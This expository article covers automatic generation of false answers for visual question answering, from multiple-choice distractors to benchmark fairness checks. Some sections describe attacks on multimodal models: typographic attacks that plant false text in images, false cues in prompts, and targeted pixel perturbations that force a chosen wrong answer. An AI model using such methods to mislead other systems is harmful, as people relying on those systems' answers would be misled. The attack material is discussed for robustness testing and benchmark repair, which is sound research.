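# Automatic generation of false answers that mislead multimodal models

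## Visual questions and the ways a false answer reaches a model

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. (Papers also use the terms MLLM, LVLM, VLM and Vision-LLM.) A common test is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model receives an image and a question about it and answers in words. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and introduced a dataset of roughly 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million human answers.

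The reference answer is the answer that a dataset records as correct. A false answer is one that is wrong for the given image and question. A language model can write believable false answers in bulk when given the question, the reference answer and an instruction to do so. A program that does this is called a generator. Test makers use its output as the wrong options, or distractors, in multiple-choice questions. Robustness researchers present a false answer to a model as a claim and check whether the model's response changes. Attackers try to force a model to give the false answer. Red teams do the same with the system owner's permission, so that the failures they find can be fixed. The model being tested or attacked is the target model.

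If a street photograph shows ten cars, the reference answer to "How many cars are there?" is "10 cars", and a generator might write "15 cars" as the false answer. In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave a language model these two counts as an example of what to write.

### From the photograph to "10 cars"

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as long lists of numbers. Most multimodal models represent a photograph the same way. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides the process into three steps: an encoder turns each input into numerical features, a fusion step combines the image and text features, and a decoder produces the output.

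*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, converts an image into tokens. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging reduces the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which can contain an entire car if it is far down the street. In Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges every two-by-two block of features into one token, and a larger photograph yields more tokens.

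The visual tokens then join the tokens of the question. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a single stream, part visual and part textual, from which the model predicts text in the ordinary way. Training rewards it only for predicting the text. If v stands for the visual tokens, q for the question and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of the answer, the textbook account in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) amounts to this:

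P(answer | image, question) = P(x₁ | v, q) × P(x₂ | v, q, x₁) × P(x₃ | v, q, x₁, x₂) × …

For the street photograph, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It might give "10" a probability of 0.6, "12" a probability of 0.15 and "15" a probability of 0.05. If it selects "10", that token joins the input and the model computes the next one, "cars". The procedure has no separate stage for counting. A blurred row of cars, a pattern learned in training or a sentence in the prompt can each lead to the false answer "15" by raising that token's probability.

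*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) measured this competition in eleven open models that take in images in eight different ways. It used pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The answer that the image supports won in 64 to 82% of cases, depending on the model. It won more often when the image was clear and when the model's expectation, measured without any image, was weak. Both effects appeared in ten of the eleven models, and the effect of clarity also appeared in three current closed models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). Together, the two effects explain only 3 to 10% of the variation between individual cases. Still, a model's answer to a visual question clearly depends on its expectations as well as the picture, and a false answer from outside competes with both.

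### Words on the screen and words in the street

A multimodal model receives typed words as text tokens and words on a sign or a shop front as part of its visual tokens. Developers work hard to make image text legible to models. The Qwen team collected 30 million samples for training Qwen3-VL to read it and synthesised about as many again in further languages. Users mostly want this, since a street sign is usually good evidence about the street, but a false sign looks much like a true one. Chung and colleagues suspect that training on mixed streams of text and visual tokens also blurs the line between the two kinds, so that a word in the picture can match up with words in the question.

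Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for where text in an image enters the language model's processing. They took photographs that contained text, made copies with the text painted out, and compared the model's internal activity on each pair. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the difference at one layer near the middle of the network. In two other model families, the signal entered earlier. When they removed a few such directions, the model largely lost its ability to read, and its accuracy on a counting test rose from 91.4% to as much as 98.3%. Counting improved in four of the five models and got worse in the fifth. They hypothesize that reading and other visual processing compete for the same capacity. If they are right, text in a street scene could interfere with counting cars even when the text contains no number.

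A number written on an image can strongly affect a model's answer. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, wrote ratings from 0 to 10 onto 700 street photographs from 14 cities and asked six models to rate how appealing each scene was. When answering directly, Qwen3-VL-8B returned the written number every time it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Gemma-4-E4B's ratings shifted by only 0.63 points on average. Visual appeal has no reference answer, so none of these ratings was strictly wrong, but two models from the same period responded very differently to the same written numbers.

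Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, found that whether typed text or an image had more influence on a model varied with the task. They paired an image that supported one answer with typed text that supported another, then made one of the two harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models shifted more when the text was harder to read, but on charts with a contradicting report, all six shifted more when the image was.

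### Four routes for "15 cars"

The false count can reach the target model as an option in a multiple-choice question. The model might have to choose from "8 cars", "10 cars", "12 cars" and "15 cars". Nobody tells the model that fifteen is right, but the list narrows what it can output, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Agrawal and colleagues offered 18 options per question. They took some of the wrong ones from people who had answered without seeing the image, some from the most frequent answers in the dataset, and the rest at random.

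A second way to give a model a false answer is to state it in the prompt, for example by adding to the question that there are fifteen cars. In *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024) call this an explicit cue and distinguish it from an implicit cue, which suggests the false answer without stating it. A remark that the street is always packed at the hour of the photograph would be an implicit cue.

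The false claim can also appear as words in the image instead of in the typed question, which is called a typographic attack. *QuISE* (2026) traces the idea to 2021 work on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In that work, a misleading written label could override the object shown. *VisualTrust* (2026) extends the idea to video, where the false claim appears on screen, and treats this separately from pressure from a user in conversation.

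In the last case "15 cars" appears nowhere in the input. An attacker changes the pixels of the photograph slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, and searches for the change that makes the model output "15 cars". Jain and colleagues call such an attack targeted. They write it as an optimisation problem whose solution is the alteration δ, no larger than a fixed limit, that brings the model's output on the altered image as close as possible to the chosen answer. An untargeted attack pushes the output away from the correct answer, and any error counts as success. In a targeted attack, the generator only supplies the target, and *Omni-Attack* (2026) includes a request to a language model for such a "plausible but incorrect answer". The method is still used against current closed models, including GPT-6 Astra in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail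 Targeting* (2026).

### False, plausible, misleading

An answer is false when it is wrong for this image and this question. If the recorded number of cars is "10", then "15 cars" is false, though it could be true of a busier street. "Purple" is also false, because a color can't answer a question about how many cars there are. "Ten" is correct because it means the same as "10". Agrawal and colleagues convert number words to digits before they compare answers, and a program that skips this step can mark a correct answer as wrong.

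An answer is plausible if it is believable before careful checking. When the question is how many cars a photograph shows, "15 cars" is plausible because it is a count with the right noun, and a viewer would have to count the cars to reject it. "Purple" is not a count, so a viewer can reject it without looking at the picture. "Ten" is as believable as "15 cars" but is correct, so plausibility alone does not make an answer usable as a distractor.

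Whether an answer is misleading depends on the model that receives it. If a picture shows ten cars, "15 cars" misleads a model that would have answered "10 cars" and now answers "15 cars". The same answer is just as false and plausible when another model still answers "10 cars", but it has not misled that model. An answer does not have to be plausible to mislead, since a model that copies any number it finds in the picture would presumably copy an absurd one too. The correct answer cannot mislead, but it can correct a model that would have answered "9 cars". Dang and colleagues tested twelve open models from 2023 and 2024 with wrong and correct answers as typed cues. Wrong cues overturned about 65% of initially correct responses, and correct cues fixed about 83% of initially wrong ones. Those models seem to have followed the cue whether it was right or wrong.

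### Three measures

Suppose a tester has 100 street photographs, each with a counting question and a generated false count. The target model answers every question twice, first without the false count and then with it.

| | Correct with the false count | Wrong with the false count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Wrong at first | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

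Suppose further that 4 of the first responses happened to equal the generated false count, and that 30 of the second ones do.

Accuracy drop is the accuracy without the misleading material minus the accuracy with it. Here it is 80% − 56% = 24 percentage points. The figure is easy to compute, but it understates the damage because it subtracts the 4 responses that changed from wrong to right from the 28 that changed from right to wrong.

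Attack success rate is the share of responses that match the chosen false answer, which here is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, also compute this share on clean inputs, because a model sometimes gives the false answer without an attack. The rise in the example is 30% − 4% = 26 points. On WorldSense, a multiple-choice test about videos, they found that the older model PandaGPT gave the attackers' answer 25.75% of the time when misleading speech was added and 25.27% of the time on clean videos, a rise of only 0.48 points. Definitions also vary with the attacker's aim, and a tester who counted every wrong response as a success would report 44% from the table.

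Misleading rate, as Dang and colleagues define it, is the share of initially correct responses that become wrong:

misleading rate = (correct at first, wrong afterwards) ÷ (correct at first) = 28 ÷ 80 = 35%

The rate allows a fairer comparison between strong and weak models because its denominator leaves out questions that the model could not answer anyway. A weaker model with 40 correct responses, of which 14 turn wrong, also has a rate of 35%, though its accuracy can fall by at most 14 points. The rate counts all wrong answers alike, so it cannot show whether the model adopted "15 cars" or was confused into giving a different wrong answer.

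Chen and Ghadiyaram compared attack success rates across routes, keeping the false answer the same. On WorldSense, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the false answer in 46.56% of cases when it came as typed text and 41.01% when it came as text on the screen, compared with 10.03% on clean videos. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the reverse order, with 53.82% for typed text and 56.72% for text on the screen. The choice of test mattered far more than the choice of route. On the visual questions of MMA-Bench, where the model has to name one of 49 classes, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the false answer in only 0.76% of cases with typed text and 2.60% with text on the screen.

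## What makes a false answer plausible

How believable a false answer is depends on what the reader can compare it with. In a multiple-choice test, a reader can compare an option with the other options, the question and the picture. An option may seem plausible in one of these comparisons but not in another.

### Form, question and image

An answer fits the form if it has the same type, unit and length as the correct answer. If the correct answer is "10 cars", then "15 cars" fits. "12 people" has the wrong unit, and "Roughly fifteen cars, most of them near the kerb" is long enough to stand out in a list of two-word options.

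An answer fits the question if someone who can't see the image would accept it as possible. "15 cars" fits because plenty of streets have fifteen cars. "4,000 cars" has the right form, but hardly any street photograph shows that many, so a reader can reject it without seeing the image.

An answer fits the image if it describes something in the picture. Suppose the photograph also shows twelve people on the pavement, and four of the ten cars are red. "12 people" fits the image, although it does not answer the question. "4 cars" also fits, because it would be correct if the question were about red cars. "15 cars" fits only loosely, because the picture shows a long row of cars, but only ten of them.

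| False answer | Fits the form | Fits the question | Fits the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cars | yes | yes | loosely |
| 4,000 cars | yes | no | no |
| 12 people | no | no | yes |
| 4 cars | yes | yes | yes |
| purple | no | no | only if something in it is purple |

Testers can check each kind of fit by withholding part of the material. If a model finds the correct answer from the options alone, something in their form or wording reveals it. If it succeeds with the question but without the image, the distractors probably fit the question badly. If it succeeds with the image but without the question, they probably fit the image badly. Test makers want scores close to chance in all three cases.

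### Distractors from people who had not seen the picture

*Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017), an early study of this kind, examined Visual7W, a dataset of questions about photographs with four options each. Annotators had written the three false answers to each question after reading it and the correct answer, but without seeing the photograph. Chao and colleagues trained a small neural network on different parts of the material and had people answer 1,000 of the questions. Guessing would score 25%.

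| Material available | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | not tested |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 88.4% |

People who saw only the question did only somewhat better than guessing, so the annotators had written distractors that fit the question well, at least for human readers. People who saw only the image were right three times out of four. For example, if the question asks which animal is running, "tiger", "lion" and "cat" are all reasonable distractors to write without seeing the photograph, but anyone who sees a dog in a park can rule them out without knowing the question.

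The network's 52.9% from the options alone has a different cause. The annotators rarely used as distractors the phrases that were correct answers elsewhere in the dataset. Each distinct correct answer appeared 7.2 times on average as a distractor, when an even spread would have given 10.7. Chao and colleagues turned this imbalance into a formula. If an answer appears t times as the correct option and d times as a distractor in the training data, and each question has K distractors, then

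P(correct | answer) = t ÷ (t + d/K)

With K = 3, an answer that was correct 6 times and a distractor 9 times gets a value of 6 ÷ (6 + 3), or about 0.67. An answer that never appeared in training gets 0.5. Choosing the option with the highest value, without using the image or the question, gave 48.73% accuracy on the test questions. A model that has learned which phrases tend to be right can therefore easily reject a distractor that looks fine to a person.

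### Distractors from other questions' correct answers

Chao and colleagues automatically replaced the human-written distractors with phrases that were correct answers to other questions. This largely removes the imbalance in wording. They made two sets of three distractors for each question.

The program created the first set of false answers by representing each question as the average of its words' vectors, finding the questions most similar to the one at hand, and taking their correct answers. These answers tend to fit the question. For example, if the question was how many cars are in a photograph of ten cars, this method could produce "15 cars" from a picture of a busier street. The program took the second set from the correct answers to other questions about the same photograph, which might include "a bus" or "on the left". These answers fit the image because each is true of something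 in it.

Some of these borrowed answers could be correct by accident. The program deleted any that contained the correct answer or were contained in it, as with "daytime" and "during the daytime". It also deleted any that were too similar in meaning to the correct answer, using a cut-off of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity was measured with WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. Some synonyms of the correct answer still got through, because "lady" and "woman" score only 0.632 on this measure, lower than "cat" and "dog" at 0.857.

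With both sets of distractors, each question had seven options and guessing scored 14.3%. After Chao and colleagues retrained the network, it scored 17.7% from the options alone, 23.6% from the image and options (down from 62.4%), and 37.8% from the question and options. It scored 52.0% with all three, so it now gained a good deal from having both the image and the question. People scored 84.1%, only 4.3 points less than before despite having three more options, which suggests that most of the new distractors really were wrong.

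Neither set of distractors would have been enough by itself. When all the distractors came from the same photograph, the network scored 84.1% with the question and options alone, and adding the image did not raise its score. When all of them came from similar questions, the network still scored 55.0% without the question.

Chao and colleagues mixed the sets because a single distractor can seldom fit both the question and the image. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the picture shows a train, the only answer that fits both is the correct one, "a train". Such distractors are easier to find for counting questions, as "4 cars" illustrates, and hardest to find for yes-or-no questions, where the only sensible distractor for "yes" is "no". The VQA dataset has many yes-or-no questions, and the new distractors lowered the full network's score on it only slightly, from 64.6% to 63.7%.

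### Answering without the question

False answers still fit the image poorly in later tests. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) ran five open models on six benchmarks, three with images and three with videos. The models averaged 61.11% when given the image or video, the question and the options, and still averaged 51.57% without the question.

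Zhang and colleagues say a question has Easy-Options Bias for a given model if the model picks the correct option from the visual input and the options alone. To find the cause, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to choose the option most similar to the picture. This scored 42.1% on average. CLIP was not given the question, so the correct answers must have matched the pictures better than the distractors did. One of the six benchmarks, MMStar, was still open to being answered without the question, although its makers had filtered its questions because earlier tests could be answered without the image.

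The paper also counts affected questions. On NExT-QA, a test about videos with five options per question, all five models found the correct answer without the question in 27.17% of cases. Independent guessing would produce that in only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so chance explains almost none of these cases. At least one model was right in 84.86% of cases, but this is much weaker evidence because independent guessing would produce 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

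### GroundAttack step by step

Zhang and colleagues built GroundAttack to repair the tests by generating new distractors while keeping the image, question and correct answer. It uses three existing models without further training.

1. A multimodal model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, describes the picture in text. For a still image, the prompt asks for at least six objects with their color, size and texture, any actions, the positions of objects relative to one another, and a sentence about the scene.
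2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives the description, the question and the correct answer, and writes 128 candidates. The prompt requires each candidate to describe something that really is in the video, to resemble the correct answer in content and structure, and yet not to answer the question correctly.
3. SigLIP, a model of the same kind as CLIP, converts each candidate into a vector. An algorithm called K-means then sorts the 128 vectors into four groups of similar candidates.
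4. SigLIP also converts the picture into a vector. For a video, the program averages the vectors of eight frames. From each group it takes the candidate most similar to the picture.

If f(o) is the vector of candidate o, f(V) the vector of the visual input and Gⱼ the j-th group, the selection is

oⱼ* = the candidate o in Gⱼ with the largest f(o) · f(V), for j = 1, 2, 3, 4

The dot product f(o) · f(V) is large when the text o matches the picture V. Grouping the candidates makes the options more varied. Otherwise, the four best matches for the ten-car photograph might all be versions of one answer, such as "4 cars", "4 red cars" and "four cars in red". With grouping, one option might come from a group of small counts and another from a group of large ones. Generating the candidates for NExT-QA and MMStar cost 8.75 dollars.

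Zhang and colleagues compared this selection method with two simpler ones, drawing at random from the 128 candidates and choosing the four best matches without grouping. The table gives the accuracy of three of their five models on NExT-QA, where guessing scores 20%.

| Distractors | Qwen2.5VL-7B | ViLA-3B | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.56% | 61.85% | 59.55% |
| Random draw from the candidates | 65.57% | 49.68% | 38.31% |
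| Best matches, no grouping | 51.80% | 37.19% | 23.38% |
| GroundAttack | 50.36% | 37.85% | 25.80% |
| Original, without the question | 62.31% | 50.42% | 52.14% |
| GroundAttack, without the question | 25.58% | 28.62% | 18.41% |

(A sentence in the paper attributes the 79.56% to the random draw and the 65.57% to the original options. Its tables agree on the order given here.)

For Qwen2.5VL-7B, the language model's candidates lowered accuracy by 14 points even when they were drawn at random, and choosing them by similarity to the picture lowered it by about 15 more. On MMStar, random candidates did not lower this model's accuracy (63.33%, against 62.53% with the original options), but selection by similarity with GroundAttack lowered it to 51.80%. Instructing a language model to write confusing answers is therefore not always enough, and most of the added difficulty on MMStar came from checking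 the candidates against the picture. The grouping had little effect on accuracy, and two of the five models scored slightly lower on NExT-QA with the ungrouped matches.

The shortcut largely disappeared. Qwen2.5VL-7B's accuracy without the question fell from 62.31% to 25.58%, and seeing the question now adds about 25 points instead of 17. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored slightly below guessing, perhaps because some of the selected distractors match the video better than the correct answer does. Some of the bias may remain. In 3.20% of cases, all five models were still right without the question. That is about a hundred times the rate independent guessing would give, although the paper treats it as the chance level.

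### Whether the harder options were wrong

Zhang and colleagues relied on manual inspection of the new distractors, without reporting an error rate, and on the fall in the models' scores. They did not run a study in which people checked the distractors. They acknowledge this limitation, which affects how to interpret the 50.36%.

A distractor that is also correct lowers a model's score too. If one distractor is also correct in a fifth of the questions, a perfect model that picks at random between the two correct options would lose 10 percentage points. GroundAttack seems particularly prone to this problem because it prompts for statements that are true of the video and then favors the ones that match the video best. Even the example in its prompt is doubtful. The question is what a white dog does after going to a cushion, and the correct answer is that it smells the black dog. One of the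 sample distractors is that it walks towards the black dog, but it may well have done both.

The 29-point drop therefore reflects both harder distractors and an unknown number of unfair questions. The result from testing models without the question is more reliable. If models can no longer find the recorded answer by matching options to the picture, the shortcut is gone, whether or not some of the other options are also correct. Humans scored 84.1% with the older distractors of Chao and colleagues, which is better evidence that those distractors are fair than there is for GroundAttack's.

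### Two prompts from 2026

Recent generators include several of these lessons in the prompt. In *Zooming without Zooming v2*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 20,400 multiple-choice questions to train multimodal models to combine details from different parts of an image. They needed fixed options so that a program could reward the model for choosing the right letter.

In the standard case, a large Qwen model receives the image, the question and the correct answer, and writes three distractors. Under the prompt's instructions, the distractors must be relevant to the image and match the correct answer in format and approximate length. According to Wei and colleagues, a mismatched format could reveal the answer. If the answer is a free phrase, the distractors must also have the same grammatical form and be equally specific. Options like "none of the above" are not allowed.

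A program then removes duplicates and anything identical to the correct answer after normalization. If fewer than three distractors remain, it fills the remaining places by rule, using neighboring integers for counts. For the ten-car photograph, it might add "9", "11" and "12". These numbers fit the form and the question, and a model has to count exactly to reject them. They are also risky, because if the reference answer is off by one, a neighboring integer is the correct answer.

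Finally, a smaller model answers each question four times, and Wei and colleagues discard the questions it always gets right. The model was never right on about a quarter of the questions they kept. They justify keeping these by pointing out that two stronger models had agreed on the reference answer. That is good evidence that the reference answer is correct, but a distractor could also be correct.

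*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) used a model's real mistakes as false answers. The paper trains a small model to judge when to trust a multimodal model's answer. To choose between versions of this small model, Rodriguez and Rohrbach turned a held-out set of 750 open-ended questions about detailed photographs into multiple-choice questions with four options. If Pixel-Reasoner, an open multimodal model that can zoom into images, had answered a question wrongly, they used its answer as one of the options.

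GPT-5 wrote the remaining distractors. It received the question, its category (counting is one of six), the correct answer, the relevant part of the image, a worked example from the same category and, where there was one, Pixel-Reasoner's mistake. The prompt instructed it to write distractors that were specific and realistic for the image. If Pixel-Reasoner had overlooked a car behind a van and answered "9 cars", GPT-5 would have received that answer and could have written similar ones.

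A real mistake has an advantage over an invented one because at least one model has already made it. The other generators have to predict whether a model would accept a false answer, based on its wording or its similarity to the picture. However, Rodriguez and Rohrbach collected mistakes from only one model, and a model that detects the car behind the van may easily reject "9 cars".

### Measuring plausibility without people

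Test makers who generate thousands of distractors can't ask people about all of them. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) proposed two automatic checks. Their generator, also called D-GEN, is a text-only Llama model that they trained on about 100,000 existing multiple-choice questions to write distractors from a question and its correct answer. They used it to replace the distractors in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each.

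Byun and Choi tested whether models rank in the same order with the new distractors as with the old ones. They ran 21 models on both versions of the test, each with and without worked examples in the prompt, which gave 42 scores per version. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which equal 1 when rankings are identical and are near 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficients were 0.99 and 0.94, so the ranking barely changed, although accuracy was about 5 points lower on average with the new distractors.

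Whether the models keep the same ranking is a fairly lenient test of the distractors. On the original questions, the models ranged from one that did little better than guessing to one that scored almost 80%, and nearly any reasonable set of distractors would keep those two in order. Distractors that were accidentally correct could also leave the ranking intact if they lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

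The entropy test looks at how undecided a model is. For options A to D, the model's scores give four probabilities, and their entropy is

H = −(p_A log₂ p_A + p_B log₂ p_B + p_C log₂ p_C + p_D log₂ p_D)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one option a probability of 1, and 2 when it gives all four options the same probability. Suppose the options for the ten-car photograph are "10 cars", "12 cars", "8 cars" and "15 cars", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 1.75. If the distractors are instead "purple", "a dog" and "on the left", the model might give "10 cars" 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, for an entropy of about 0.24.

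Byun and Choi measured entropy with three large models in four groups of subjects. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between the old and new distractors. For Qwen2.5-72B in the humanities, for example, average entropy was 0.507 with the old distractors and 0.528 with the new. The differences are small, but entropy was higher with the new distractors in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which agrees with the lower accuracy.

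High entropy doesn't prove that distractors are good. A model that gives two options a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 1, whether both options are correct or one is correct and the other is plausible but false. Both tests also need good distractors for comparison, as Byun and Choi point out, so they can't validate a generator on a dataset that has none. This seriously limits their use for visual questions, where the original distractors are often poor.

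### Measuring plausibility with people

In educational testing, a common rule of thumb is that a distractor works if at least about 5% of examinees choose it. Suppose 200 people answer the question about the ten cars, and 150 choose "10 cars", 35 choose "12 cars", 12 choose "15 cars" and 3 choose "8 cars". "12 cars" and "15 cars" work, because 17.5% and 6% of people chose them. Only 1.5% chose "8 cars", so a test maker would replace it.

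The rule measures plausibility directly, but only for the people who took the test. Careful counters might all reject "15 cars". The rule is also harder to apply to models. A single model that always gives the same response chooses one option 100% of the time, so a tester would need many models or repeated random samples from one. A distractor that is actually correct would also easily pass the 5% mark.

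Raters can score a distractor's plausibility and falsity separately. Byun and Choi collected ratings from 1 to 5 for D-GEN's distractors on seven kinds of text task, with 100 questions for each. Average scores for the ability to distract ranged from 3.99 in translation to 4.98 in mathematics. The average score for being clearly incorrect was 5.00 in mathematics but only 3.76 in commonsense reasoning. One commonsense question asks for a plausible effect of a student forgetting an assignment, and the recorded answer is that she made up an excuse. D-GEN's distractors included "She got in trouble", which is just as good an answer.

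Byun and Choi also tried using GPT-4o as a rater, but it confused plausibility with correctness. It gave low scores to 123 of 700 items, and in 32 of those it marked the distractor down for being incorrect, even though distractors are meant to be incorrect. They went back to human raters and used GPT-4o only to help with the translation questions.

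## How to make sure that a generated answer is wrong

The more a false answer has in common with the correct one, the harder it is to reject. For the photograph of ten cars, "11 cars" is harder to reject than "15 cars", but it is also only one car away from the correct answer. Because the most plausible false answers are so close to the true ones, a small error about what is true can give a question two correct options.

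### Synonyms and vaguer answers

A program can easily learn that "ten" and "10" mean the same, but other synonyms depend on the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) describes an exam question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The recorded answer is "zero", and a language model had written "does not change" as a distractor. The two are not dictionary synonyms, but they mean the same thing as answers to this question.

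Programs that score open-ended answers can also mark acceptable answers wrong. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to re-examine answers that the official scoring of ST-VQA, a test about text in photographs, had marked wrong. Between 28% and 48% of them were acceptable, depending on the model that gave them. A generator that collects models' recorded mistakes as distractors would collect these correct answers too.

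If the correct answer is "10 cars", then "at least five cars" is also correct, because "10 cars" entails it. The two are not synonyms, since "at least five cars" would also be true of a street with seven. A filter that removes only synonyms would therefore keep "at least five cars" as a false answer.

Whether a vaguer answer does harm depends on how it is used. In a multiple-choice test, most people would prefer "10 cars" to "at least five cars" because it is more precise. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which generated questions from UK public health guidance, lists "multiple correct answers" as a flaw only when another option is equally valid. But if a tester presents "at least five cars" as a false claim when there are 10, a model that accepts it has made no mistake. The stricter rule in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) is safer for that purpose, because it rejects a distractor if any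 reasonable interpretation of the source could support it as correct.

### Near counts in a crowded street

Suppose one of the ten cars is mostly hidden behind a van, and another is a few pixels wide at the end of the street. One careful person might count ten cars, another might count eleven, and a third might include the van. "11 cars" is then the most plausible distractor, but also the one most likely to be a correct answer.

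Reference answers also tend to be wrong about counts. *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of long-term memory with images and sound, estimates that about 97.8% of its reference answers are correct. In a follow-up sample, the remaining errors mostly involved fine-grained visual counts, illegible price tags and occasional conflicts between sound and image.

Suppose the recorded count is off by one in 4% of crowded photographs. If the options always include both neighboring integers, the true count is on the list and marked wrong in all of those cases. If the nearest distractors are three away, as with "7 cars" and "13 cars" for a recorded count of 10, the true count is never on the list, and the recorded answer is still the closest option. Wider spacing makes the question easier but keeps it fair when the annotator has missed a car.

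A generated answer may also describe something that the photograph does not show but does not rule out. For example, a generator might write "a cyclist" as a false answer to the question of what is behind the van. No cyclist is visible, but one could be hidden there. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* addresses the same problem in scientific papers. One language model proposes four to six candidates by changing numbers, categories, directions of change, scope or entities, and a separate step checks each of them. A candidate is kept only if specific evidence contradicts it under the conditions the question sets. Absence from the source is not enough. By this rule, if a photograph shows fewer than 15 cars, "15 cars" is a safe false answer to "How many cars are visible in the photograph?" but not to "How many cars are parked on this street?", because other cars may be parked out of view.

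### When the reference answer is the mistake

If an image shows eleven cars but the dataset records ten, a good generator may well write "11 cars". A check that compares the new answer with the recorded one will then accept the correct count as a false answer.

Some datasets contain many faulty samples. *DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026) filtered 33 datasets for multimodal models and discarded up to 42% of the samples in each. The highest figure came from the autonomous-driving part of the MME-RealWorld test. The reasons included wrong labels, ambiguous questions and images too poor for a person to recognize the object.

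Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined 50,000 questions from VQA v2, a later version of the VQA dataset. VQA v2 has ten human answers per question and uses the most common one as the reference. Guo calls a reference answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten people gave it. The reference answer was disputed for 19% of all the questions and for 66% of those that six multimodal models all failed. These are not error rates, because people may have only worded the same answer differently.

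When every model fails a question, the reference answer is worth checking. Guo counted the labeling errors in ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, using labels that people had rechecked. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, used agreement between models to find suspicious reference answers in MMStar. They ran three fairly small models on its 1,500 questions. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model whose answer could be read chose the same option, which differed from the recorded answer. The share was highest for fine-grained perception, at 14.4%.

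These 134 are only candidates for correction, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, compared with 26 to 27% when questions were paired at random. All the models can therefore agree on an option marked wrong either because the reference answer is wrong or because the distractor is excellent, and someone has to look at the picture to tell which.

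### Adversarial matching

An early method for balancing plausibility against falsity comes from the Visual Commonsense Reasoning dataset, which contains 290,000 multiple-choice questions about 110,000 film scenes. Zellers and colleagues (2018), in *From Recognition to Cognition*, asked people to write only questions, correct answers and reasons for them. A program then took the distractors from the correct answers to other questions, as Chao and colleagues had done, but chose them with an explicit formula. For question qᵢ with correct answer rᵢ, a candidate rⱼ from another question gets the weight

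W(i, j) = log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ))

P_rel is the estimated probability that the candidate is a valid answer to the question. Zellers and colleagues estimated it with a language model trained to distinguish real answers from random ones. The first term is near 0 for a relevant candidate and strongly negative for an irrelevant one.

P_sim estimates how likely the candidate is to mean the same as the correct answer. A second model computes the probability that the candidate entails the correct answer and the probability of the reverse, and the program uses the larger one. If the correct answer is "ten cars", this catches "at least five cars" as well as "ten cars" itself. It also penalizes some usable distractors, such as "ten red cars", which entails "ten cars" but is false if only four are red.

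The number λ sets how much similarity counts. The following example returns to the question about the ten cars, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Candidate | P_rel | P_sim | W at λ = 0.01 | W at λ = 0.1 | W at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten cars | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.14 | −0.50 | −4.02 |
| 15 cars | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| at least five cars | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.39 | −0.66 | −3.35 |
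| purple | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.62 |

At λ = 0.1, the weight of "15 cars" is log 0.80 + 0.1 × log 0.95 = −0.223 − 0.005 = −0.228. This is the highest weight in its column, which makes it the best distractor. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is too weak, and the synonym "ten cars" has the highest weight.

The program runs three rounds. In each round, it assigns every answer to exactly one other question so that the total weight is as large as possible, rather than giving each question its best candidate. Each answer is therefore correct once and a distractor three times, which removes the imbalance that Chao and colleagues found in Visual7W. A language model that saw only the four answers scored 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

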